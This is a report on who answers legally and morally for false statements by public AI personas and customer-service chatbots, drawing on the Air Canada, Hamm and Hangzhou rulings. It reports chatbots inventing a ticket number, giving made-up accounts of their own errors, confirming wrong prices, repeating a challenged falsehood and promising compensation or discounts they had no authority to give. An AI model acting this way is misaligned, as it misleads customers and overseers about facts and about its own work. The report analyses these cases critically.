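# Who answers for what a persistent AI persona tells the public

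## What a public AI persona is, and who stands behind it

A persistent AI persona is a named or branded AI character that keeps one public identity across many conversations or broadcasts. Shops and banks use personas to answer customers, broadcasters use them to present news, and some companies sell them as companions. Most run on a large language model, a program trained on a vast body of text to produce plausible continuations of whatever text it receives. The audience can be very large. The AI customer-service platform of Australia's Commonwealth Bank handles more than 2 million conversations a month, according to *Human-like AI not always the answer in customer service* (Septianto, 2026). Some of what personas tell the public is false. Engineers call it a hallucination when a model presents a false statement as fact, though many wrong answers have more ordinary causes.

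In July 2026, one of those duller causes led to an error at Who Gives A Crap, an Australian company that sells toilet paper by subscription. Its co-founder had emailed subscribers that deliveries would cost "a few dollars" more. The price of 48 rolls was rising from $66 to $69.50, but a typo in one customer's email gave the new price as $69.50 for 24 rolls. That would have more than doubled the price per roll, so the customer wrote back to check. CXM's *Toilet Paper, a Typo, and a Customer Service AI Agent* recounts that an AI agent replied that the subscription "will indeed be changing" to the wrong figure and apologized for "unclear messaging". The reply went out under the name of the company's "Customer Happiness Team", according to Mitchell (2026), in *Another AI Agent Taken Offline for Lying to a Customer*.

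Several people contributed to that reply. Somebody made the typo, or set up the mailing that contained it. Somebody decided that software could answer customers in a team's name, wrote its instructions, and chose which records it could consult. Another company, which nobody has publicly named, trained the model, and there may have been a supplier in between. KODIF, in its *Case study Who Gives a Crap*, describes running chat and email support for the company, including 1,554 email tickets in the first quarter of 2026. Nothing public connects KODIF's system with the wrong price. According to KODIF's account, the software marks an email ticket as solved once it has answered the question, and leaves it open for a human only when something in the wording or context calls for review. Customers never see such a rule, but whoever writes it decides which false replies staff will ever read.

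### How a persona is put together

The first part of a public AI persona is a trained model. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), published by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes two phases of training. During pre-training, the model learns to predict what comes next in books, news articles, code and forum threads. Predicting a character's next line well requires some representation of that character, so the model becomes able to imitate many characters. During post-training, the developer supplies dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" and adjusts the model's parameters to make helpful and accurate replies more likely and harmful or inaccurate ones less likely. On this view, the public is talking to the Assistant, one of many characters the model could write. Marks and his co-authors are unsure how complete this account is, but it helps explain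 some odd behaviour, such as when a Claude model running a vending business told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie.

A company can create its own persona by writing a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. The prompt might specify a name, a cheerful tone and a rule that refund disputes go to a human. Anyone who pays for access to a model can usually write a system prompt, and can rewrite it in an afternoon.

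Character training goes deeper, because it changes the model itself. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, published the first open version of the method. They wrote about ten first-person statements for each of eleven personas, including sarcastic, loving and malicious ones. A second, "teacher" model answered a set of prompts in character, using these statements as instructions. The researchers trained the target model to prefer the teacher's answers to its own ordinary ones. They then had it write 12,000 texts in character, including self-descriptions and conversations with a copy of itself, and trained it further on those. The resulting personas held up better than prompted ones against users who tried to break them. The experiments used three fairly small models, and large developers disclose little about their own methods. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 13* calls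 character training largely unexplored in the public literature as of mid-2026. Some developers do publish their aims. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude's Constitution*, describe at length the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for Claude.

The difference that matters here is who can fix a fault. A company that wrote a bad system prompt can fix it, but a fault in the trained character may be fixable only by people who can retrain the model.

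The persona also needs a store of documents, because a model has no built-in knowledge of a particular shop's refund rules. In a typical arrangement, which Stanford University describes for its own staff, the service connects to the organisation's files, indexes them, and converts them into numerical form so that software can find passages close in meaning to a question. The model then drafts its answer from those passages. If the store is out of date, the answer will be too. Uri Gal, a professor of business information systems, makes this point in the University of Sydney's *Woolworths' AI agent rambled about its 'mother'* (2026) about Olive, the AI assistant of the Australian supermarket chain Woolworths, which had misquoted the prices of basic items. A language model doesn't know today's prices unless someone has connected it to a live database.

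Many personas also have memory. In the simplest designs, software saves parts of earlier conversations and adds them to the model's input when the same customer returns. Computer Weekly's *Woolworths to power Olive digital assistant with agentic AI* reports that the Google platform Woolworths adopted for Olive in 2026 can keep the context of a conversation when a customer moves from one channel to another.

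The last part of a persona is its name, along with a face, a voice or a social media account. It is the easiest part to make and probably the one that most affects trust. Gal cites research in which customers engaged more with chatbots that had a name and a personality, and trusted them more, but were also more disappointed when the chatbots failed.

### The same name over different machinery

Woolworths, the Australian supermarket chain, has had an assistant called Olive since 2018, a company spokesperson told the Taipei Times (2026). In early 2026, customers who gave Olive their date of birth found it talking about its mother, and some assumed that the AI had gone wrong. Woolworths explained that a staff member had written those lines several years earlier and that it had now removed them, according to *Australian supermarket giant reins in AI assistant claiming to be human* (2026), an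 AFP report published by RNZ. In late June, Woolworths Group (2026) announced that a new version of Olive, running on Google's Gemini Enterprise, would reach all users of its app in July.

Customers saw one Olive throughout, so a complaint about "what Olive said" means little without a date and, ideally, a record of the model, scripts and instructions in use that day. Small changes can matter too. DPD, a British parcel company, had used AI in its customer chat for years when, in January 2024, the chatbot swore at a customer and wrote a poem insulting the company. TechInformed reported that DPD blamed a system update from the day before.

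Conversely, a character can survive a change of model. Maiya and her co-authors ranked the traits that each of their three models favoured. The average correlation between the models' rankings rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training on the same personas. A company could replace the underlying model, and many customers might not notice.

### Why a persona cannot explain its own mistake

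When someone asks the persona what went wrong, the model generates a new answer from the conversation so far and any records its software can reach. It ordinarily has no stored account of the computation behind its earlier reply, so it produces a plausible explanation.

In *AI Agent Can't Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy* (2026), Landymore describes an investor named Matt Smith who received 72 eggs he hadn't asked for and demanded a reason from the AI agent that had filled his cart. The agent first replied that it could find no note explaining the choice, then suggested that it had misread the line for eggs in a photo of his shopping list. When Smith pointed out that the list had no such line, the agent said it had added the eggs "without any reason". Only the first of these replies rests on anything like a check of the records.

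Leading questions make a persona's account of itself less reliable. Mitchell recounts that in April 2026 Facebook's support agent gave a customer a case number for a ticket that did not exist. When the customer asked whether it had intentionally misled him, it replied "Yeah, kinda" and said it had made up the number "to play along". Meta can check its systems for the missing ticket, but not for the supposed intention, which came from the customer's question. Marks and colleagues mention a stranger case, in which OpenAI's o3 model blamed errors on its clumsy handling of a nonexistent MacBook Pro.

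A persona's explanation of its own behavior is weak evidence of the cause, though it may be right and can help an engineer decide where to look. The same is true of public apologies, such as those posted by Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Logs of the prompt, the retrieved documents and the model version are much better evidence, and they belong to the companies.

### Developer, deployer and operator

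In this report, the developer is the organisation that trains the underlying model. The deployer puts the persona before the public under its own name or brand. The operator runs the persona day to day by setting its instructions, watching its output and making changes. The deployer is often also the operator, but a vendor or a platform can operate the persona instead.

For the new Olive, Google is the developer and Woolworths is the deployer. Woolworths also does much of an operator's work. A deployer can do a lot about a model's errors without changing the model. Woolworths staff built eight automated "judges" that check answers before customers see them, according to iTnews' *Woolworths gives agentic-powered Olive chatbot to its 200,000 staff*. One recalculates every sum and price, and another checks whether a basket that was supposed to cost $20 does. A similar check against the subscription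 records might well have stopped the toilet-paper reply.

The chain of companies behind a persona can be longer. Coveo, a software vendor, says in *Third-party AI models* that its products use OpenAI models through Microsoft's cloud and other models through Amazon's, and that its business customers must obey those suppliers' terms. If a shop buys such a product, shoppers see only the shop, though a vendor, a cloud company and a model developer are behind it.

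Statutes classify the same companies differently. For example, the word "operator" has different meanings in the European Union's AI Act and California's companion-chatbot law, Senate Bill 243 of 2025.

| Law | Statutory name | Whom it covers | Closest to |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Provider | Whoever develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or has one developed, and markets it or puts the system into service under its own name or trademark | Developer, and sometimes a deployer that commissions and brands a persona |
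| EU AI Act | Deployer | Whoever uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes | Deployer, often also the operator |
| EU AI Act | Operator | Providers and deployers, plus product manufacturers, authorised representatives, importers and distributors | Everyone in the chain |
| California SB 243 | Operator | Whoever makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in California | Usually the deployer |

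The first row can apply to shops and broadcasters that don't expect it to. In Europe, a company that never trained a model can still count as a provider if it has a system built and puts it into service under its own brand. Whether a company is a provider has mattered in practice for chatbots since 2 August 2026, when the Act's transparency rules began to bind both those who build AI systems and those who use them (MinterEllisonRuddWatts, *AI transparency*, 2026).

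### Five ways the law can reach them

A customer may try to hold a business to its chatbot's promise under contract law. *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, an article from a Syracuse University law journal, applies the doctrine of apparent authority, which depends on what the business led customers to believe the chatbot could do, regardless of what the business had privately allowed.

Negligent misrepresentation covers careless false information that causes loss to someone who reasonably relied on it. *Contentious AI*, by the law firm MinterEllison, gives the example of Air Canada, which lost a case on this ground after its chatbot misinformed a customer.

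Defamation law protects the people and organisations a persona talks about, who may never have used it. They can have a claim if a false statement damages their reputation. German courts also apply personality rights in similar cases.

Product liability makes a producer liable for harm caused by a defective product, often without proof of carelessness. It can extend beyond the deployer to the developer if the court accepts that software, or its output, is a product.

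Consumer and media regulators can often act before anyone has proved a loss. In November 2026, New Zealand's Commerce Commission told businesses that the Fair Trading Act makes them responsible for what their chatbots tell customers, even when another company supplied them, according to News Wire's *Commerce Commission AI guidance for New Zealand businesses* (2026).

In consumer disputes, Lucia Dorian of the law firm Pinsent Masons expects courts, at least initially, to place the risk on the companies that use AI. She thinks cases will be harder where one company builds a tool and others further along the supply chain use it, as happens with a large share of personas.

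### Paying, correcting and being to blame

Liability here means having to pay for harm. It requires a harm and a legal way to make the party that caused it pay. CXM found no lasting damage in the toilet-paper case, so there may have been nothing to pay for.

A false statement can need correcting even when nobody has lost money. Correction means stopping the statement from recurring, putting the true one on record, and telling the people who received the false one. Who Gives A Crap did most of this quickly. It shut the agent down, emailed the customer the right price, and said it had found and fixed the root cause. A thorough correction would also include a search for other customers who got wrong answers from the same agent, but the press accounts don't mention one. Any legal duty to take these steps is separate from liability for damages. A court may order a company to stop repeating a falsehood,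 to pay damages, or to do both.

Moral responsibility is wider and harder to settle. It depends on who could have foreseen the error, who could have prevented it, and who chose not to try. Several people can bear it at once, and one person's share doesn't cancel another's. The typo in the email doesn't excuse letting an agent confirm prices it had not checked. A developer may deserve some blame for selling a model that tends to agree with whoever is typing, even where no court would order the developer to pay damages.

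Either the persona or the organisation behind it may acknowledge an error. The agent apologised for "unclear messaging" in the same message that gave the wrong price, and the company had to send the correct one.

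## Air Canada's chatbot and the refund rule it got wrong

Jake Moffatt learned of an airline chatbot's mistake only after buying two plane tickets, whereas the toilet-paper customer questioned the wrong price before paying. This account comes from *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which the Civil Resolution Tribunal decided on 14 February 2024. The tribunal handles small claims in British Columbia, Canada, and its mandate is to do so quickly, economically and informally.

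Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the support chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the immediate family. The chatbot replied that customers who had "already travelled" could still claim the reduced rate by sending in a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to another page of the airline's site, where the policy ruled out requests made after travel was complete. Moffatt kept a screenshot of the reply.

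Moffatt also phoned the airline that day, and a representative said the reduced fare would be about $380 each way, in Canadian dollars. No evidence showed whether the representative mentioned applying afterwards. Moffatt paid $794.98 to fly out on 12 November and $845.38 to fly home on the 18th.

Moffatt first applied for the refund on 17 November, well within the 90 days. That was also the day before the flight home, so Moffatt had arguably met the airline's real rule for half of the trip, though the tribunal didn't address this point. Air Canada refused to pay. On 5 February 2023 Moffatt emailed the screenshot, and three days later a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". The representative pointed to the link and said the airline had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot. This was a year before the ruling, and Air Canada still would not refund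 the difference. It later told the tribunal that it had provided a $200 coupon as a goodwill gesture, which Moffatt said they had not accepted.

### The five elements

Moffatt had no lawyer and never used the words "negligent misrepresentation". Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case from the written evidence, inferred that this was the claim. He applied a five-part test, citing the Supreme Court of Canada's 1993 decision in *Queen v. Cognos*.

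For the claim to succeed, Air Canada had to owe Moffatt a duty of care. Rivers found that it did, based on the ordinary relationship between a service provider and a consumer. The statement also had to be untrue, inaccurate or misleading, which the airline had mostly conceded in an email.

The third element, negligence, is the weakest part of the decision. Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate, but he did not say specifically what the airline should have done. Barry Sookman, a Canadian technology lawyer, regrets this gap. He suggests that Air Canada might have described how it trained and tested the chatbot, and argued that the answer was wrong but not negligent. The airline did neither. Formally, Moffatt had to prove carelessness on the balance of probabilities, but a passenger cannot know how an airline tests its software. Rivers seems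 to have inferred carelessness from the wrong answer and the airline's failure to explain it.

Moffatt also had to have reasonably relied on the statement. Rivers found that they had, because a customer had no reason to know that one part of the site was accurate and another was not. Finally, the reliance had to cause a loss. Moffatt told the tribunal that they would not have flown at the last minute at full fare. Rivers believed this, partly because Moffatt had looked into the reduced fares beforehand and then pursued the refund diligently.

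### The "separate legal entity"

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including the chatbot. Read literally, that would cover its human staff too. The airline didn't explain the argument. In paragraph 27, Rivers wrote that Air Canada was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He said the chatbot was interactive but "still just a part of Air Canada's website", and that the airline was responsible for all the information there, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot.

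The decision shows only that Rivers thought Air Canada's argument amounted to the separate-entity theory, though news stories often present the theory as something the airline said outright. The person making the argument may not have been a lawyer. Daly (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, an email exchange among private-law scholars, pointed out that an employee represented the airline and that this tribunal generally excludes lawyers. In the same exchange, Barry Allan of the University of Otago wondered whether the idea came from defamation cases in which courts had cleared Google of responsibility for automated search results. If so, it was a poor fit, because a search engine mostly shows what other people have written, while Air Canada's chatbot was describing the airline's own refund policy.

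Kelvin Low, another participant, thought paragraph 27 "must be correct". In his view, a company may use whatever technology it likes to make statements, but should expect to be liable if they are misrepresentations. Older law supports this view. Sookman cites *State Farm v. Bockhorst*, in which an American appeals court in 1972 held an insurer to a policy renewal that its computer had made. He also quotes a British Columbia judgment: "Liability is not avoided by automating the actions in question."

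### The right answer one click away

Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on its website, on a page the chatbot's reply linked to. Rivers answered that the airline had not explained why the "Bereavement travel" page was "inherently more trustworthy" than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of a website against another.

On these facts, the tribunal had good grounds to find the customer's reliance on the chatbot reasonable. People use a support chatbot to avoid reading policy pages, and the reply included no warning that the linked page would contradict it. A prominent notice telling customers to confirm every answer before buying might have made the question harder, but the decision mentions no such notice.

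The airline also relied on its tariff, the published terms on which it carries passengers. It made claims about these terms but did not give the tribunal a copy. Rivers held that the airline, as a "sophisticated litigant", should know better and that it had not proved a contractual defence. Low asked the other scholars what the terms were and whether they would survive scrutiny in Canada if used against a consumer, but the emails contain no answer.

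### What the mistake cost

Rivers aimed to put Moffatt in the position they would have been in without the misrepresentation, so he awarded the difference between what Moffatt had paid and what the two flights would have cost at the bereavement rate. Air Canada had not disclosed that rate, so he assumed that any better evidence would have hurt its case and accepted the $380 from the phone call. To that he added the fixed charges and taxes, which a bereavement ticket would also have carried.

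The award was $650.88. With $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees, the total came to $812.02.

The sum looks slightly too low. Rivers listed the components of each fare, and they add up as follows.

| Canadian dollars | Vancouver to Toronto | Toronto to Vancouver | Correct total | Tribunal's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid | 695.00 + 62.12 + 37.86 = 794.98 | 681.00 + 67.12 + 97.26 = 845.38 | 1,640.36 | 1,630.36 |
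| Payable at the bereavement rate | 380.00 + 62.12 + 22.11 = 464.23 | 380.00 + 67.12 + 58.13 = 505.25 | 969.48 | 979.48 |
| Difference | 330.75 | 340.13 | 670.88 | 650.88 |

Rivers made two $10 errors, and both cost Moffatt money. He gave the total paid as $1,630.36, although the two fares he had quoted earlier add up to $1,640.36. He also gave the outbound flight's bereavement rate as $474.23, when its parts add up to $464.23. The damages should have been $670.88. Moffatt had subtracted correctly to get a loss of $880.36 before taxes and charges, but Rivers changed this to $870.36.

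### What a small-claims decision leaves open

No other court has to follow the ruling. Moffatt could have enforced the order through the Provincial Court of British Columbia to collect the money, but that wouldn't have made the reasoning a precedent. Steve Hedley, who started the scholars' exchange, called the ruling a low-level decision that analysed the problem "only rather superficially".

The Air Canada case may not be about AI at all. The company did not tell the tribunal how its chatbot worked. *Proving AI's misrepresentations*, in the Canadian Bar Association's National Magazine, reports that a spokesperson said the company had developed the chatbot before generative AI became available. *A Word of Caution*, a commentary by the law firm McMillan, raises the possibility that the chatbot was rule-based and matched keywords to an outdated script. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026)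 puts the case under a heading about AI hallucinations and calls the refund policy "fabricated", but nobody has shown that software invented the policy, and a member of staff may have written it.

After reading the spokesperson's statement, Sookman added a note to his commentary saying that, if the statement is accurate, the decision offers no insight into liability for AI-powered chatbots. That goes a little too far, because the reasoning in paragraph 27 rests on the website being Air Canada's and would apply equally to a language model. The technology could matter for negligence. If an employee writes a false refund rule into a script, or leaves an old one there, the carelessness is easy to see. If a model produces a false rule from accurate documents, the dispute is about how well the company tested the model and what checks it ran on the answers.

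Reliance could also become harder to prove. Sookman asked in National Magazine whether it is reasonable to rely on an AI's advice when you know such systems can be unreliable. McMillan recommends that companies post warnings about inaccurate answers, but cautions that the warnings may not fully protect them. Neither point arose in the case Rivers decided.

The tribunal member did not have to divide the blame, because Air Canada was the only company in the case. Meghan Bridges, a commercial litigator, told National Magazine that the big unanswered question is whether an AI developer owes a duty of care to a customer with whom it has no contract.

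### How others have used it

The dispute was over only $812.02, but McMillan noted that the case had already made international news and told companies in similar disputes to "strongly consider settling". *Lying Chatbot Makes Airline Liable* (St-Hilaire, 2025) is a comment on the case in the UBC Law Review.

Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha (2026), of the law firm Webber Wentzel, consider in *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability* whether the Air Canada ruling would persuade a South African court. They accept that it doesn't bind anyone there and that no reported South African case has tested the point. But South African law already recognises negligent misrepresentation, and the Consumer Protection Act of 2008 prohibits misleading representations to consumers. They think liability for a chatbot's misstatements would likely rest "squarely with the company that deployed it".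 Their prediction, made as lawyers who advise companies, is reasonable because it needs no new legal rule. New Zealand's Commerce Commission also based its chatbot guidance on existing law, News Wire reports.

### The German doctors who were not specialists

The closest later case to Moffatt's is German, though a court in Hangzhou, China, has also ruled on a chatbot's promise of compensation. On 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm decided a claim against Aesthetify, a beauty-treatment company whose two managing directors are doctors known publicly as "Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick". The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW, which brought the claim, has published the judgment.

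In April 2025 somebody asked the chatbot on Aesthetify's website whether Rick and Nick were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. It answered yes. In response to two more questions, it called them "specialists in aesthetic medicine" and "specialists in aesthetic treatments", titles that do not exist in Germany. Neither doctor had completed specialist training. Each answer ended with an offer to book an appointment or came with praise for the doctors' expertise.

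Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, so its answers were not the company's own conduct. It added that an outside firm, Curia Consulting, had built, configured and trained the chatbot using only Aesthetify's website texts and FAQs, which contained no false claim about the two directors. If so, the chatbot's false claim was much closer to a true hallucination than anything Air Canada's chatbot is known to have said.

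The court rejected this argument. It treated the chatbot as a technical means that Aesthetify used to communicate with potential patients and had enough control over. It drew on a 2021 ruling by Germany's Federal Court of Justice about a company's software that assembled contracts from users' answers. Nobody at the company had decided on each contract either, but the company had chosen to offer the service. The court held that the chatbot was not a third party and that Aesthetify also had to answer for its IT contractor. Härting's *A chatbot gone astray*, a German law firm's account, identifies responsibility for the tool and sufficient influence over it as the two decisive factors.

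After the association's warning letter, Aesthetify had the chatbot switched off at once. It came back with an instruction to answer neutrally when a question contained "Facharzt", the German word for a specialist, and a filter that kept the word out of its answers. The judges took the ease of this fix as evidence that Aesthetify had been in control all along. They added that even if it had mattered how careful the company was, it should have foreseen such an obvious question and dealt with it before launch.

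Aesthetify also tried a version of the defence that had failed Air Canada. It argued that customers know AI makes mistakes and would look at the doctors' accurate profiles on the site. The judges found no such general awareness. They wrote that many consumers particularly trust a computer's answer because they think machines make fewer mistakes than people do. They cited no research for this, but made the good point that Aesthetify would hardly have chosen the chatbot to talk to customers who distrusted it. The court left open whether the outcome would change if a user had provoked the false answer with a slanted question.

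Moffatt received money after proving negligence and a personal loss. The German association had to prove neither because it sued under unfair competition law. It won an order against repeating the claims, backed by fines of up to €250,000 per breach, plus €260 for its warning letter. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) suggests that courts are in effect making companies strictly liable, meaning liable regardless of care, for what chatbots say on the companies' own sites. That describes the Hamm ruling well, but the Canadian decision still requires negligence, although very little was needed to establish it. DLA Piper found no similar American decision as of June 2026, and California has had a statute since 2025 barring the defence that an AI caused the harm autonomously.

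The Hamm ruling also bears on what counts as correcting an error. Aesthetify had admitted the false answers in a letter, called them a "regrettable technical oversight" and changed the chatbot so that it could not repeat them. But it refused to sign an undertaking to pay a penalty if the claims recurred. The court held that the legal risk of repetition remained without one, and it granted the injunction. According to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), the judgment was not yet final in June 2026, and the court had given leave to appeal to the Federal Court of Justice because the legal questions were new.

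## The Chinese chatbot that promised to pay for its own mistake

In June 2025 a man named Liang used a Chinese AI app to look up a university for his sibling's college application. The app gave him false information about a campus, then promised him money if the information was wrong. Liang sued the company behind it at the Hangzhou Internet Court in eastern China. Reports don't name the company, but it had trained the model and released and operated the app, so there was no other company to blame.

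Song and Wu (2026) give the fullest account in *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉*, a report for People's Court Daily, the newspaper of China's Supreme People's Court. When Liang objected to the false answer, the app kept replying that the campus existed. It then promised, as translated by Li (2026) in *AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000, Court Says It Doesn't Have to Pay*, "If the generated content is incorrect, I will compensate you 100,000 yuan." When Liang gave the app admissions information from the university's website, it admitted the error and suggested that he sue in Hangzhou. He sued there for only 9,999 yuan and lost.

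Accounts differ on the error and on the date of the ruling. Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* describes an invented campus, while Li describes a real main campus in the wrong place. Ivy Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, dates the ruling to January 2026, when the case made the news. But according to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026), written by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, the court announced on 29 December 2025 that the judgment was already in effect. Neither side appealed. The judgment was still unpublished in February 2026, so its reasoning is known from summaries.

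### Whose promise it was

Under Chinese civil law, the question is whether a promise is a "declaration of intention", an outward statement meant to create legal rights or duties. Song and Wu list four reasons why the court thought the chatbot's promise was not. First, an AI is not a person in civil law, so it cannot make such a declaration, or carry one as the company's agent, representative or messenger. Second, the company had not used the model as a tool to set or convey any intention to pay. Third, social attitudes and business custom did not yet give users good grounds for relying on a randomly generated promise. Fourth, there was no evidence that the company had ever indicated it would be bound by what the model wrote.

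The point about legal personality settles very little, although it made the headlines. A railway can be bound by a printed ticket, which isn't a person either. Air Canada's chatbot was no more a person than Liang's app, and the tribunal in British Columbia took that as a reason to hold the airline responsible. The rest of the Hangzhou reasoning matters more, and it depends on how the company behaved. If a company connects a chatbot to its refund system and sends customers to the chatbot to settle claims, it is using the chatbot to convey its decisions, and customers have much better grounds for believing what they read.

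### Why Liang had to prove fault

Liang also argued that the false information itself had wronged him. Under product liability, he would not have had to show that the company was careless. The court held that the app was a service, not a product, and applied the ordinary fault rule in Article 1165 of China's Civil Code. The European Union's new product liability directive, by contrast, counts software as a product.

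The court reasoned that a general chatbot has no specific purpose to test its quality against, and that its provider can't foresee or control its answers well enough. It added that text is not normally dangerous in the way the Civil Code's stricter rules require. It also feared that liability without fault would overburden providers and hold back the industry. Xiao Wan, who heads the court's cross-border trade tribunal, defended this concern in a comment printed with Song and Wu's report, warning of a "chilling effect" on a young technology.

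The practical grounds are good for an app that people can ask about anything, but weaker for a shop's customer-service persona, because someone can test its answers against the refund policy. The German judges in Hamm readily found that Aesthetify controlled its chatbot.

To hold the company liable, the court had to find a wrong as well as fault. Liang complained of a missed chance to apply and of the cost of checking the facts and bringing the case. Because these losses were purely financial, rather than injuries to his person, property or reputation, the court would not infer a wrong from them. It asked instead whether the company had broken any of three duties of care.

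| Duty | What it requires | How the company stood |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal content | Strict review to keep out toxic, harmful and illegal material | Wrong information about a campus is inaccurate but not prohibited |
| Warning users | Conspicuous notice that answers may be wrong, and a direct warning at the time where the stakes are high | It had notices on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat interface |
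| Accuracy | Technical measures that are standard in the industry | It had the model draft answers from retrieved documents and added several layers of safeguards |

In his comment on the case, Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University, explains that a provider is at fault if its model generates illegal content, but only has to make reasonable efforts to ensure accuracy. This follows China's 2023 measures on generative AI, which, as CTILS points out, require providers to take effective steps to improve accuracy but don't require every answer to be true. The company had also completed the security filings and assessments that the state requires for such models.

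The duty to warn looks too easy to meet. A standing notice that answers may be wrong is less effective when the app repeats an answer the user has challenged and offers to bet on it. The court called for more direct warnings in some situations. Song and Wu describe these as situations involving a person's major interests, which could well include choosing a university. CTILS describes them more narrowly, as professional questions affecting personal or property safety, and that may be why the general notices were enough here. The accuracy duty is also weak, since it requires a provider to reach only the average level of the market, so if every company's chatbot invented campuses, no company would be at fault.

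The court said that providers of health care, psychological counselling or emotional companionship services must meet higher technical requirements and give users special protection. A companion character could therefore fail a test that Liang's app passed.

Liang would have lost even if the company had been careless, because he gave the court no evidence of loss and it found that the false answer had played no real part in the application decision. The case leaves open how the court would treat someone who acted on a false answer and was harmed as a result, which CTILS also names as the open question. The law may differ for people whom a chatbot describes falsely. Zhu (2026), in *论人工智能生成错误个人信息的侵权责任*, argues that courts should presume fault when the provider is legally a handler of personal information, so the provider would have to prove that it had been careful.

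Other Chinese courts don't have to follow this first-instance judgment, but Cheng expects them to find it very useful.

### Would Liang have won in Canada?

Liang would probably not have succeeded in a claim for negligent misrepresentation, which requires reasonable reliance and a resulting loss, because he had neither. He disputed the answer in the same conversation and found the correct information himself, whereas Moffatt had paid for two flights.

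Moffatt would have had a decent case in Hangzhou. The loss was easy to calculate, and an airline that puts a chatbot on its website to explain its fares is using it to convey its own terms. Evidence of precautions was central to the Hangzhou company's defence, and Air Canada produced none.

Most of the difference between the two results therefore comes from the facts, but some comes from the law. The Canadian tribunal needed very little to find carelessness, while the Hangzhou court set out what a careful provider does and gave considerable weight to general warnings and the needs of the industry. A company that keeps good records but has a faulty chatbot would fare better under the Hangzhou court's approach.

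Air Canada's chatbot described the airline's own rules, while Liang's app described somebody else's campus. That accounts for the difference between the cases over false information but not over the promise, because whether the company would pay 100,000 yuan was its own business. The promise had no connection with the app's job. People used the app to find information and write text, and nobody had set it up to settle claims against its maker.

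The two claimants also wanted different things. Moffatt recovered the money the mistake had cost him, whereas enforcing the chatbot's promise in full would have given Liang 100,000 yuan for a mistake that, as far as the court could tell, had cost him nothing.

### When a company should keep its chatbot's promise

The law has long dealt with employees who promise more than their employer allows. An employee has actual authority to do what the employer has permitted. Apparent authority comes from the employer's conduct, so an employee can't create it by claiming to have it.

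A chatbot can't strictly be an agent if it isn't a legal person, but *The Bot Gave Away the Store* argues that courts can apply the same idea without treating AI as a legal person. The Hangzhou court partly did this by asking whether the company had shown any willingness to be bound and whether users had good reason to rely on the promise. On that approach Liang's claim fails easily, because the only sign that the company would pay was the chatbot's own text. The same reasoning applies to a Chinese security guard mentioned by Sixth Tone. An AI offered him 100,000 yuan to sign his poetry with its company and proposed a date for the signing.

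A British dispute from February 2026 is less clear-cut. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* takes it from a Reddit post, so the details are uncertain. A customer spent an hour persuading a small business's chatbot to offer a discount and keep raising it. At 80%, the chatbot produced a coupon code, but the ordering system rejected it. The customer still placed an order worth thousands of pounds, paid a deposit and typed the code into the comments. The chatbot had no permission to give discounts, and the owner cancelled the order and refunded the deposit. Shops offer discounts, and this chatbot was on an official channel, so a customer who received a 10% code without pressing for it might have had a fair claim, but this customer had plenty of reasons to doubt the offer.

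Everyday complaints are harder for companies to dismiss. *The AI service paradox* (Ji, 2026) describes a Chinese shopper who was promised a compensation coupon within 24 hours by a chatbot. The coupon never came, and a human agent said that the AI's response "does not count". People's Daily's *被AI客服“答非所问”折磨？* (2026) describes a food courier who contested a 50-yuan fine. The delivery platform's chatbot agreed to refund it, but a human then told him that the chatbot's replies were for reference only.

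The China Consumers Association reviewed complaints from the first half of 2026 and found companies refusing to honour AI statements about fees, discounts and after-sales terms that customers had relied on when making purchases. One excuse was that AI answers do not represent the company's position, according to Legal Daily's *AI与人工客服流转规则有“标”可依* (2026).

Liao Huaixue, a lawyer at the firm Tahota, told the overseas edition of People's Daily (*AI客服“转人工”难？*, 2026) that customers may reasonably rely on a chatbot if the company has placed it at the official service entrance, let it look up information, open tickets and confirm orders, and given no clear warning. Liao is in effect describing apparent authority, which gives customers a stronger position than Liang had.

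A national standard that took effect on 1 September 2026 is meant to prevent such promises. The same article reports that, under the standard, a chatbot may explain the rules on prices, refunds or compensation, collect documents and open a ticket, but a human or a set procedure should give the final confirmation. A company shouldn't be able to escape a promise by arguing that the customer should have known it wasn't final, unless the company had made that limit plain to the customer. Wu Yansong, who helped draft the standard, told People's Daily that businesses can't refuse to keep a promise merely because an AI made it. The standard is only a recommendation, and nobody can be fined for ignoring it.

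A company should honor its chatbot's promise if it concerns the kind of business the company gave the chatbot to handle, and if the customer believed it in good faith and had no obvious reason to doubt it. The courier should therefore get his 50 yuan. A small-print disclaimer shouldn't change that, because the company chose to have the chatbot answer complaints in its name.

### China's rules on human-like AI

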